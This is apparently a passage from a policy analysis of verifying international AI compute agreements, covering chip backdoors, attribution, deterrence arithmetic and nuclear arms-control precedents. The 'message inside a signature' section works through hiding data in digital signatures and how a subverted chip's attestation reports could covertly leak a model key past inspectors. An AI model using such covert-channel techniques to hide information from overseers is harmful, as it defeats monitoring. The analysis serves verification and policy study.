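A state might plant a backdoor, leave it unused until a war, and then disable its rival's chips in an afternoon. By then it would have little left to lose from exposure. With the gain *G* large and the loss *L* close to zero, the probability of detection needed to deter the state approaches 100 per cent, which no realistic inspection would achieve.

A state has to plant a backdoor in peacetime, when exposure would still do it serious damage, and the backdoor has to survive until a crisis. If inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of finding it each year, they have a 41 per cent chance of finding it within five years (1 − 0.9^5). The rival may also replace the chips before war comes. Operators can make a remote trigger harder to use by cutting the data centre off from outside networks, although a backdoor set to act on a certain date would still work.

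*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* points out that a state can improve its odds of cheating by building a copy of the inspection system, practising against it in secret, and using only the attacks that work reliably. It would still have to beat every layer of the real system at once. Rehearsal is a serious concern for a government that runs its army or power grid on foreign chips, but it matters less for training reports, because a state that falsifies them has to keep doing so for as long as the agreement lasts.

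### A bug or a backdoor

If a Chinese laboratory found a weakness in an American trust anchor, NVIDIA could call it a mistake, thank the laboratory and issue a fix. This explanation would be plausible because chips contain many accidental flaws.

Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, proposes that a mechanism must meet three tests to count as a backdoor, namely intent, consent and access. A laboratory may be able to show that a flaw gives someone access and that the owner never agreed to it. It usually can't show intent, because an engineer could have produced the same faulty circuit by mistake or under instruction. *Backdoors*, by Thomas and Francillon, offers a formal definition and observes that people still find the vast majority of real backdoors by laborious manual analysis. It also introduces a notion of deniability to help with reasoning about who is responsible for a flaw.

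Deniability reduces the chance of punishment even if inspection works well. Suppose a laboratory has a 63 per cent chance of finding an alteration, but can convince other governments that it was deliberate for only one in four of the alterations it finds. The chance of the full penalty is then about 16 per cent. A government that is deterred only when this chance is at least 20 per cent would have held back if detection alone were enough for punishment, but now has reason to go ahead.

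An honest design mistake appears in every unit, so a circuit that differs only in the chips sent to one customer is much harder to excuse as a bug. So is a firmware version that the vendor signed only for selected machines. Inspectors who can compare many chips therefore push a cheater towards flaws shared by the whole class of chips, which are easier to pass off as bugs but also weaken the cheater's own computers.

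An agreement could also avoid the question of intent by rejecting reports from a flawed chip until the owner has fixed or replaced it, whoever was at fault. The cheater would lose the use of its false reports even if it persuaded everyone that the flaw was accidental. But the rule would often penalize honest makers too. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities for 2024, which suggests how frequently the rule might interrupt reports.

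### Who altered the chip

Even when nobody doubts that an alteration was deliberate, several parties may have been able to make it. If the laboratory finds an extra circuit in an H100, Washington could blame the factory in Taiwan, Taipei could blame the designer, and both could suggest that China had recruited somebody at the factory. Cyberattacks are hard to attribute for the same reason. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* gives the example of Titan Rain, a series of attacks on American networks in the early 2000s. Experts suspected the Chinese government, but Chinese civilians acting alone, or another country posing as China, could have been responsible.

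*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who faces several possible attackers, sees an unreliable signal of who attacked, and wants to punish only the guilty one. In the model, an attacker who becomes more aggressive draws suspicion away from the others, who then have less to fear and become more aggressive themselves. Better detection can therefore weaken deterrence if the additional attacks detected are hard to attribute. Deterrence can also weaken if the defender insists on too much certainty before acting. It improves if the defender can commit in advance to a plan of retaliation.

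A buyer can stop using a compromised chip without knowing who altered it, and the designer loses sales either way. Governments could go further and hold each maker's state responsible for its product, no matter who altered it. The Space Liability Convention of 1972 is a precedent. It makes a launching state absolutely liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground, and states that launch an object together share that liability. A similar rule for chips would give Washington and Taipei a strong reason to guard the factory, but it would also let a third country sabotage the agreement by planting a circuit and waiting for an inspector to find it.

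### Years of gain before exposure

Secrets tend to come out slowly, and Crypto AG's lasted for decades. If a secret has a 5 per cent chance of leaking each year, the chance of exposure over ten years is about 40 per cent. That would deter a government that won't cheat if the chance is above 20 per cent. But if it needs only two years to build the AI system it wants, the chance of exposure in that time is under 10 per cent, and the government may care little about being exposed later.

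Aarne and Petrie have a simple model of this problem, in which the state that first breaks an agreement gets a head start in a race to build advanced AI. Give the agreement a value of 1 to each side. Let *V* be the value of winning the race, *c* the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, and *w* the chance that the first to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing is worth nothing. Cheating does not pay when

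*V* × (1 − *c*) × *w* < 1.

With *V* = 1.5 and *c* = 0.1, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater's chance of winning, *w*, is above 74 per cent. If its rival detects the violation quickly and joins the race, *w* stays close to 50 per cent and the agreement holds. A subverted anchor matters in this model because it delays detection and so increases the cheater's head start.

The result depends heavily on *V*, which nobody can measure. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the threshold drops to 56 per cent, and even a modest lead would make cheating worthwhile. Leaders who believe advanced AI would give them lasting dominance would presumably put *V* higher still. The model also leaves out any penalty beyond the end of the agreement, so it understates the deterrent if other governments would respond with sanctions.

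Inspectors can limit the harm from the delay by testing the sample before the chips go into service, so that a cheater can't profit from a visible alteration while the laboratory is still working. They can also keep sampled chips, images and records, and examine them again as methods improve. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* makes a similar point about stored evidence of computing work, since a cheater would have to predict what later software might detect. Neither measure shortens the life of a copied key, for which the main hope is an insider who reports the copying or good intelligence.

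### False alarms

Inspectors will sometimes accuse an honest state. Aumann and Lindell's procedures never accuse a party that hasn't cheated, but a laboratory with blurred images and ageing equipment can't guarantee that. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* notes that a failed check may come from a cosmic ray or a software error as well as an attack, and warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation.

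Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that Washington has altered the chips. An inspection raises the alarm 63 per cent of the time if it has, and 5 per cent of the time if it hasn't. When the alarm sounds, the chance that Washington has cheated is

(0.05 × 0.63) / (0.05 × 0.63 + 0.95 × 0.05),

or about 40 per cent. Beijing would be more likely to be wrong than right if it walked out. Now let a second laboratory recheck the evidence, and suppose it always confirms a real alteration but repeats a false alarm only 5 per cent of the time. If both laboratories agree, the chance rises to about 93 per cent.

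False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state that expects punishment anyway has less reason to stay honest. If *f* is the chance that an honest state suffers the full penalty, honesty has an expected cost of *f* × *L*, and the threshold becomes

*d* > (*G* + *f* × *L*) / (*G* + *L*).

With *G* = 1, *L* = 4 and *f* = 5 per cent, the detection chance has to exceed 24 per cent instead of 20 per cent. If *f* were 25 per cent, it would have to exceed 40 per cent.

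Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with ambiguous evidence should respond in stages. It would begin by asking for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts like those that arms control treaties have used. It could then inspect the suspect site more closely, ask for information it would not normally see, and in an extreme case demand that the prover switch off some of its computers during the investigation. They propose partial penalties for a state that tries many small, ambiguous violations. Responding in stages gives honest governments a way to clear themselves, but each stage takes time that a cheater can use as part of its head start.

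### What exposure has cost

The thresholds depend on *L*, so it matters how much exposure has hurt those responsible. The damage to firms has varied enormously. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in about 11 million of its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only while a test was running. A subverted anchor would behave in much the same way. The scandal cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion. It paid so much because it sold cars in countries whose courts and regulators could punish it.

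Foreign customers of a chip firm have fewer ways to punish it. After the Snowden leaks, Cisco reported in November 2013 that orders from China had fallen 18 per cent, and one of its executives said the revelations were making customers hesitate. But Cisco's annual sales were higher in 2015 than in 2013. Baker and colleagues note more generally that companies often face low penalties for weak security. A firm that expects to lose a few contracts will probably resist its government less than one that expects to go bankrupt.

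States have faced even smaller penalties. In December 2013 Brazil chose Swedish fighter jets over Boeing's for a contract worth $4.5 billion, and a Brazilian official told Reuters that American spying had ruined Boeing's chances. The United States also had some tense talks with its allies, but no court fined it, and the major American technology firms kept most of their foreign business. Judging by this record, *L* looks small compared with the value of decades of other governments' secrets, which suggests that the United States was right to expect a net gain from espionage.

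But those operations broke no agreement that Washington wanted to keep. A state that falsified reports under an AI treaty would risk losing the treaty, including its rival's restraint. If it signed because it feared an uncontrolled race, the loss could be much larger than a few cancelled orders. If it signed mainly to slow its rival while it carried on in secret, the loss would be small. The rival would find it hard to tell the two motives apart.

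Beijing's estimate of *p* is therefore the chance that Washington tries to cheat multiplied by the chance that it escapes detection. Suppose Beijing puts the first at 20 per cent and expects its inspectors to catch 63 per cent of attempts. Then *p* is 0.2 × 0.37, or about 7 per cent. A government that could tolerate 10 per cent, as in the earlier example where the loss was nine times the gain, would accept that risk, but one whose limit is 1 per cent would not. To bring *p* down to 1 per cent with the same inspectors, Beijing would have to put the chance of Washington trying to cheat below 3 per cent.

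## What nuclear arms control accepted

The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties for decades, although neither could rule out cheating by the other. Their leaders had to decide how much undetected cheating they could tolerate, which is the choice in premise 4. In a few cases they also had to decide whether to accept a machine the other side had built.

### Adequate and effective verification

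The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced their first agreements in 1972 and the SALT II treaty in 1979. Each side checked the other with "national technical means", the treaties' term for its own satellites, radars and listening posts, and promised not to interfere with the other's. Washington did not have to trust any Soviet equipment, but it had to accept that its satellites could miss things, especially inside buildings.

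The Carter administration called SALT II adequately verifiable. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, told the Senate that the test was whether the United States could identify cheating large enough to pose a significant risk, and do so in time to respond. Les Aspin, a Democratic congressman, argued in *The Verification of the SALT II Agreement* (Scientific American, 1979) that American surveillance could detect any Soviet attempt to gain a significant military advantage by violating the treaty.

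SALT II would eventually have limited each side to 2,250 missile launchers and heavy bombers. Fifty secret missiles would have added about 2 per cent to the Soviet total and changed little in a war. Several hundred would have needed factories, bases and crews that satellites were much more likely to detect.

This can be a reasonable standard even if small violations often go undetected. Under the earlier condition, *p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*), a state can accept a high chance of undetected cheating if the loss from it is small. If fifty secret missiles would cost the United States a quarter of what it gained from the treaty, it could sign as long as it thought the chance of such cheating was below 80 per cent. A large violation would raise *L*, but it would also be easier to detect, which lowers *p*.

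Critics said that the word "adequate" excused a weak treaty, because the administration had worked out what its satellites could see and then declared that this was enough. While the talks were under way, the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* cited allegations that Moscow had stretched or broken the 1972 agreements, and signs that it was developing ways to hinder American monitoring. The critics' case grew stronger in early 1979, when the United States lost listening posts that had tracked Soviet missile tests because of the Iranian revolution.

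Everard, in *The SCC and the First Reagan Administration*, quotes a joke by Amrom Katz, a specialist in aerial reconnaissance, "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden". Katz had a point, because a clean record looks the same whether a rival is honest or good at hiding things. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention that banned such weapons, and Western governments had little more than suspicions until a scientist defected in 1989. But the joke applies equally to every treaty and, like the strict reading of premise 4, leaves out the harm of having no limit at all.

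Ronald Reagan's administration demanded "effective" verification instead. According to Everard, it also played down the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body in which the two sides discussed suspected violations. Allegations of Soviet cheating became harder for the commission to resolve once they appeared in the press.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It allowed far more access than SALT, including resident inspectors at the gates of a missile plant in each country. In the Senate's 1988 hearings on the treaty, Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, defined effective verification as the ability of the United States to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond effectively and deny the other side the benefit.

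Nitze's definition is very close to Brown's, although Nitze had been a leading opponent of SALT II. The Reagan administration had obtained much better access, but it too accepted that some cheating could go undetected if it did not matter militarily. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations, which partly addressed the worry that small breaches could add up.

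The INF Treaty's record was mixed. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) reported that East Germany had secretly held 24 Soviet-made SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned. Moscow said it had transferred them before the treaty took effect. In 2014 Washington accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and later dated the first flight tests to the late 2000s. Washington had detected the violation but had not kept Russia from benefiting from it, since by the time Washington left the treaty in 2019, it said Russia had deployed the missile.

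### The IAEA's numbers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. It has put numbers on what counts as significant and what counts as in time. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb, allowing for losses in processing. The agency's basic goals are:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time within which the IAEA aims to detect a diversion |
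|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The times roughly match how long a state would need to turn each material into a bomb component. The IAEA relaxes some of them for states that give it wider access and in which it has found no sign of undeclared activity.

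It also sets target probabilities for detection, usually 90, 50 or 20 per cent, depending on the material and what other checks are in place. Suppose a store holds *N* containers, and somebody would have to empty *D* of them to collect a significant quantity. To have a probability *P* of checking at least one of the emptied containers, inspectors need to check about

*N* × (1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*D*))

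containers. If there are 500 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, a thief has to empty four to collect 8 kg. Inspectors would have to check 219 containers for a 90 per cent chance of detection, 80 for a 50 per cent chance, and only 28 for a 20 per cent chance. Even the lowest target could deter a government that stood to lose much more than it gained.

An official international inspectorate therefore works with an openly stated chance of failure, and governments accept its conclusions. But its inspectors can measure a container's radiation and put the container back, whereas a laboratory that opened 219 of 500 chips would destroy almost half of them.

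Physicists at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, criticised the numbers in the 1990s, arguing that a skilled designer could build a bomb with much less than 8 kg of plutonium. The IAEA's worst failure, however, came from not inspecting the right buildings, which better instruments would not have fixed. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a weapons programme partly in undeclared buildings at a site the agency had been visiting regularly.

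An AI agreement has no accepted equivalent of a significant quantity. The limit of 10^26 operations could serve as one, with a detection time shorter than the months that a training run takes. That detection time would be shorter than the IAEA's goal for low-enriched uranium. The verifier would also be judging the consequences of a model nobody had seen, whereas physicists know fairly well what 8 kg of plutonium can do.

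### A message inside a signature

The SALT treaties relied on each side's own satellites for verification, but American officials also considered a system that would have put Soviet equipment in American missile silos. Simmons (1998) recalls in *The history of subliminal channels* that in 1978 the United States was looking for a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them.

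ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) summarises the plan from a longer account by Simmons. Trucks would move 100 missiles among 1,000 silos and also carry dummy loads, so that a Soviet first strike would have to hit every silo. Each silo would have a sealed unit containing missile sensors, a transmitter and a Soviet-built cryptographic module. When Moscow sent a query, the unit would send back "missile" or "no missile" with a checksum. More than 100 "missile" replies would mean that the United States had cheated.

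The Soviets wanted their own cryptography in the unit so that the Americans could not forge its answers. The Americans needed to be sure that the answers carried no other information. Ten extra bits would be enough to identify a silo, because they can express 1,024 different numbers, and Moscow could then aim at the 100 silos that held missiles.

The module encrypts each answer with a secret key. The Americans hold a matching key that decrypts answers but cannot create them, so they can confirm that an answer contains only what it should. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at the American weapons laboratory Sandia, realised that the module could secretly send extra bits even if the Americans read every message. His paper *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985) explains how.

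Suppose that the module has two secret encryption keys, and that the Americans' key decrypts the output of either one to the same message. The module uses one key to send a hidden 0 and the other to send a hidden 1. The Americans decrypt the answer, see "no missile" and pass the answer on. Moscow knows both keys, so it can work out which one the module used. More keys could hide more bits. Each hidden bit reduces protection against forgery by one bit, and detecting the trick can be as hard as breaking the cipher.

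Digital signatures offer more room, because many types contain a random number that outsiders cannot check. In a scheme invented by Taher Elgamal, everyone knows a prime number *q* and a base *w*, and the signer has a secret key *u*. To sign a message *m*, the signer picks a random number *r* and calculates *x*, the remainder when *w*^*r* is divided by *q*. The signer then finds a number *y* such that

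*m* = *u* × *x* + *r* × *y*,

where the two sides only have to leave the same remainder when divided by *q* − 1. The signature is the pair *x* and *y*.

A dishonest signer can use a hidden message in place of *r*. For example, if *q* = 23, *w* = 5, *u* = 6, the open message is 11 and the hidden message is 7, then *x* = 17 and *y* = 9, which anyone can confirm is a valid signature on 11. An accomplice who knows *u* can recover the 7 by subtracting 6 × 17 from 11 and dividing by 9, working with remainders after division by 22. Nobody else can tell that *r* was not random.

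The same trick could work on an AI chip. NVIDIA's H100 signs its attestation reports with ECDSA, a scheme from the same family. Suppose Chinese data centres used American chips and sent the chips' reports to Washington. A single report from a subverted chip could hide the 256-bit key that protects a Chinese model, and an American agency with a copy of the chip's signing key could recover the hidden key. The Chinese operator could inspect every report before sending it and find nothing wrong.

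Some signature schemes allow only one valid signature for each message, so the signer cannot hide data in the choice of signature. According to ScienceBlogs, the NSA thought Simmons's channel worked in theory but would have been easy to prevent in practice. That may be right, but the experts had missed the flaw and approved the protocol before it reached Sandia.

The Americans never deployed the system. Simmons attributed this to its cost, not to the flaw. Some details of his story are doubtful. SALT II did not limit Minuteman missiles to 100, and a reader of ScienceBlogs suggested that he had confused the Minuteman with a later missile, the MX. The cryptography does not depend on the type of missile.

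Simmons later proposed a general solution in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*. It combines two or more authentication systems, each from a different party, so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. Forging a message undetected would require every party to collude. For a chip, this would mean a signature from an American key and another from a Chinese one. This would prevent either government from misusing the signing keys alone, the form of subversion that is hardest for a laboratory to detect. But Simmons assumed that the sensor could be trusted and that cheats could tamper only with its data. If a chip's meter undercounts, the wrong number will still carry both signatures.

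### An X-ray machine at Votkinsk

The INF Treaty put a machine made by a rival into regular use. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled both the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. According to a US government history on the Federation of American Scientists website, the main differences were that the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and that the second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. Inspectors had to detect this 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister on a railcar.

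Soviet negotiators proposed letting American inspectors use imaging devices. The United States built CargoScan, a large X-ray machine that measured the length and diameter of the second stage as the railcar passed through. Until it was ready, inspectors examined canisters from the outside and could choose up to eight a year at random to be opened.

The Americans declared the machine operational in February 1990, but the Soviets disagreed. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they raised concerns about how it stored data on magnetic tape, how the two sides would operate it together, and X-ray safety. The Los Angeles Times reported that they wanted to stop the machine from photographing more of the missile than was needed to measure it. Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, recalls in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015) that the Soviets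 also worried about the effect of X-rays on the missile's solid fuel.

On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the factory. The two sides agreed to keep it in an inspection building under joint watch while their governments talked. On 9 March the Soviets announced that the missile would leave without a scan. They opened the canister at the Americans' request, and Lifflander and his colleagues shone torches along a missile that appeared to be an SS-25. Two more missiles then left without passing through CargoScan. James Baker sent a protest to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both countries spent five days at the site agreeing on technical and operational changes. CargoScan was scanning missiles by the end of March. Lifflander says that Washington classed the incident as an "ambiguity", not a violation.

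CargoScan is strong evidence that a state can accept a rival's equipment at one of its most secret factories if it can negotiate what the equipment records. The Soviets controlled the site, watched the machine at work and had the expertise to object to specific features. As a fallback, inspectors could open a canister and look, whereas opening a chip would not show them how many operations it had performed.

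The example covers only one of Beijing's fears, however. The Americans were the verifiers and had built CargoScan themselves, so they had no reason to think it would give them false readings. The danger was that it would reveal too much to them, as an American chip in a Chinese data centre might. The official in Beijing who reads reports from Texas has to worry that the reports are false, because firms on the side she is checking designed the device and installed its keys.

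The two sides also used very different technology. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the Americans in Votkinsk had 28 television cameras and an infrared scanner that sent the dimensions of passing vehicles to a computer. At the corresponding American plant in Magna, Utah, the Soviets had four cameras and measured vehicles with a long black-and-white striped pole. The pole was slower, but anyone could see that it had no hidden functions.

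### A detector that both sides must trust

Most treaties counted missiles, bombers and launchers, which states can see or measure without learning how a warhead works. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) calls these delivery systems a reliable proxy for a state's ability to strike. A treaty that limited warheads would be harder to check, because an inspector would need to confirm that an object in a container was a real warhead, and measuring its radiation could reveal its design.

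The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the IAEA to be able to confirm that plutonium and uranium removed from weapons programmes stayed out of them, even if some of the material was still in secret shapes. The proposed equipment had an information barrier, which processed the secret measurements internally and displayed only a pass or a fail.

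*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes two demands on the measuring device. The host has to be confident that it cannot leak secrets, even if it malfunctions. The inspector has to be confident that it reports the true result and has no hidden switch that lets the host change it. Specialists call the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication.

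The two checks conflict. An inspector wants to take the device apart after a measurement, but by then it may contain data about the warhead, so the host will not release it. The host suspects a leak if the inspector builds the device, and the inspector suspects a false result if the host builds it. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* notes more generally that an electronic information barrier moves the verification problem into software and components that also need checking for backdoors.

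American researchers built a system for the initiative that checked six properties of an object, using four computers to collect data from the detectors and a fifth to combine the results. In August 2000 they showed Russian specialists the system measuring a secret plutonium component at Los Alamos. Russian scientists later built their own system and demonstrated it in 2009. But the initiative ended without an agreement in force, and the IAEA never used the equipment for its intended purpose.

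Kütt and Glaser conclude that thirty years of research had produced no system that met both the host's and the inspector's demands, and they blame a lack of trust in the electronics. This is the best evidence in the nuclear record for the argument against foreign anchors, because the specialists were capable and the devices were much simpler than an AI chip. The evidence would be stronger if a treaty had depended on the equipment, but no treaty in force required inspectors to authenticate warheads, so neither government was under much pressure to accept an imperfect device.

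### Letting the other side choose

When one side has to build the equipment, the other can choose which unit to use and take apart a sample of the rest. The designers of seismic stations for a proposed ban on nuclear tests considered this approach. The chosen station would sit in a borehole filled with concrete, where its own seismometers would detect anyone trying to dig it out. It would generate its signing key after both sides had sealed it, so neither could disown a message by claiming that an official had defected with the key.

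The 1990 protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited the size of underground nuclear tests, put a similar rule into force. Visiting inspectors had to bring two identical sets of certain measuring equipment, and the host chose which set they used and could examine the other. There was little time to see how well the rule worked, because the Soviet Union had already carried out its last test and the United States stopped testing in 1992.

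Suppose a host builds ten detectors and rigs one. The inspectors pick one at random to use and five to dismantle in their own laboratory. The rigged detector has a 10 per cent chance of being used and a 50 per cent chance of being dismantled. If the inspectors can recognise the alteration, the host is five times as likely to be caught as to benefit. If the host rigs all ten, the inspectors will certainly use a rigged one, but they will also have five copies to study.

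The odds of catching a rigged device are far worse for AI chips. If inspectors open one chip in 1,000, a rigged chip is 999 times as likely to go into service as to reach a laboratory. Even there, the alteration would be harder to recognise than one in a radiation detector.

Random selection can also help with the reference warhead. Some detectors compare an object with a template, a recording of the radiation from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Kütt and Glaser suggest that inspectors could choose this warhead at random from those deployed on missiles. The host could then corrupt the template only by putting fake warheads on working missiles, which would weaken its own deterrent.

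### A processor from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser tried to avoid the suspicion that modern electronics raise by building their prototype around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s whose processor, the MOS 6502, dates from the 1970s.

Kütt and Glaser give two reasons for trusting an old chip like the 6502. It has so little computing power that hiding a function in it would be extremely difficult. It is also implausible that someone rigged it forty years ago to defeat a warhead inspection nobody had yet designed, and that the weakness has stayed hidden since. The 6502 has only 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a replica from separate transistors. Kütt and Glaser doubt that any other processor is better understood at that level.

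The prototype records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at the rate expected in an inspection, and sorts them into twelve energy bands. If *M* is the count in a band for the object and *T* is the count for the template, the program calculates (*M* − *T*)² / *T* for each band and adds up the twelve results. A low total means the object matches the template. The two sides would have to negotiate how high a total to allow, since warheads of the same type differ slightly in age and manufacture.

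The team made 450 measurements with small radioactive sources in a mock-up warhead. The results were essentially as good as those from a modern detector, and the system could detect subtle differences between sources. But the team did not test the system on a real warhead or have a rival government try to break it. The prototype needed two new circuit boards, whose parts include a commercial power module and a chip that converts the detector's signals into numbers. The argument from age does not apply to those parts, although Kütt and Glaser published the board designs and say that separate components could replace the power module.

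A cheater could also put a modern chip in an old-looking case, so the inspector would have to open some of the processors and compare them with the published photographs. This is practical for a 6502 because its smallest features, about eight thousandths of a millimetre across, are visible under an ordinary microscope.

Other researchers have removed the processor. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, built a proof-of-concept system from separate analogue components that counts neutrons only in chosen energy ranges, so it never records the full spectrum, which could reveal a warhead's design. Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, made a passive sensor that needs neither trusted electronics nor conventional cryptography. Both are laboratory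 demonstrations, and there is no treaty to use them under. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, has expired, and *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) notes that no nuclear arms control agreement is now in force anywhere.

### How far the parallel goes

The nuclear record is strong evidence against the strict reading of premise 4. Rival governments with thousands of warheads aimed at each other signed agreements knowing that the other side might cheat undetected. They could accept that risk partly because they relied mainly on their own satellites for evidence, and because large violations were easier to see than small ones.

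A subverted anchor removes both advantages. If the maker's state can sign false counts, hiding a run ten times over the limit takes no more effort than hiding one just above it. The loss *L* from undetected cheating then has no obvious ceiling. Beijing would need other evidence that gets stronger as the violation grows, such as electricity use. Ansari considers power monitoring usable today for finding large computing sites. But it cannot by itself distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, and no published study reports its false alarm rate.

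The harms also differ. A faulty warhead detector could miss a violation or leak secrets, but it could not disable the host's missiles. An AI chip runs the host's own work and handles its models and data, so a hidden weakness could expose them or shut down a data centre. A state might therefore accept a foreign chip's reports as evidence but refuse to run its own work on that chip.

The detector's advantage in simplicity is even greater. An H100 has about as many transistors as 19 million of the 6502 processors that Kütt and Glaser used, and no one could train a modern model on forty-year-old chips. The part that needs to be trusted could be much smaller than the whole chip, though. Ansari describes a proposal for security blocks that would check that the owner had a licence for each stretch of computing. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, about as many as nine 6502s, and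 would be repeated about 10,000 times across the chip. But Ansari thinks this transistor budget is tight once designers add protection against physical attacks, and the blocks would be on the same modern silicon as the rest of the chip, with features far too small to inspect with an ordinary microscope.

Ansari argues for a tamper-evident standard like the IAEA's, starting with a distinction between three kinds of opponent. Commercial firms would mostly attack the software, which current techniques can in principle prevent. Well-funded groups outside government could attack some chips physically, so tampering has to cost them more than complying. Governments with specialist laboratories could defeat the protection on any single chip, but doing this to thousands would be too expensive. Against governments, it would be enough for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors could find later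 by examining chips or spotting inconsistencies in a register.

He acknowledges that a government's more serious option is to plant a backdoor during design, manufacture or packaging, putting it in a whole production run. Tamper evidence helps less against this, because a chip's makers also close its casing, whereas the IAEA supplies and checks its own seals. If each rival added its own seal, as Simmons's principle suggests, both would know that nobody had tampered with the chip afterwards. They would still have to determine what was inside it when they sealed it.

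Ansari also thinks the comparison with the IAEA is imperfect because the agency works with the consent of its member states and cannot switch off their reactors remotely. Chips with built-in controls could let the few states that produce them switch off other states' chips remotely.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists, says in *Verification of Frontier AI* that rivals would need to audit the hardware and software jointly to be confident there were no backdoors. Experts disagree widely about whether hardware checks between states can work. The most optimistic estimate the board cites is that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic is that it is impossible. Thirty years of work on warhead detectors makes two years look unlikely, though those projects never had a treaty ready to use their results.

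## How governments have treated each other's hardware

Governments often buy computers from their rivals without any treaty or agreed test of whether the machines can be trusted. Their purchases and refusals are the best evidence of whether a government will accept a foreign anchor, though not of whether it should. The closest case to the Texas example is the dispute over NVIDIA's chips, which involves the same firm and the same two governments.

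### A bill to locate chips

The dispute grew out of the smuggling of NVIDIA processors into China. The United States has banned sales of the most advanced ones to China since 2022, and smugglers have moved many of them there through Southeast Asia. In May 2025 members of both parties in Congress introduced the Chip Security Act. The text quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* would have given the Commerce Secretary 180 days after the law passed to require "location verification" on advanced chips before export. Exporters would also have had to report violations, such as a disabled tracker.

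The bill did not specify a technique. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the most popular candidate, which measures delay. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its own key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. Because the signal travels both ways, a reply after *t* milliseconds means the chip is at most 150 × *t* km away.

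Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there could not answer a Singapore server in less than about 17 milliseconds. If a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia answers in five milliseconds, it is within 750 km of the server and cannot be in Shenzhen. A slow reply does not by itself show that the chip has gone to China, since a busy network could also cause the delay.

The method would also be cheap. A research group quoted by Transformer estimated that it would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total, a year. It does not require a way to switch chips off, but it works only if nobody has copied the chip's key.

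In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips. Industry groups asked Congress to reconsider a bill whose tracking requirements they called burdensome. According to Transformer, NVIDIA feared that foreign customers would lose trust in its products.

### The summons over the H20

NVIDIA designed the H20, a less capable processor, to comply with American export rules for China. Washington blocked its sale in April 2025 and lifted the block in July. On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors and suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems.

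Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, summoned NVIDIA. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator justified the summons by saying that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Citing China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, the regulator told the firm to explain the H20's "backdoor" risks and submit supporting documents.

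Neither ground for the summons was a finding about the H20 itself. A proposal in Congress describes what future chips might contain, and a firm can have a mature technology without having installed it in a particular product. The regulator published no laboratory results. A summons is also a fairly mild step in Chinese law and does not normally count as a penalty.

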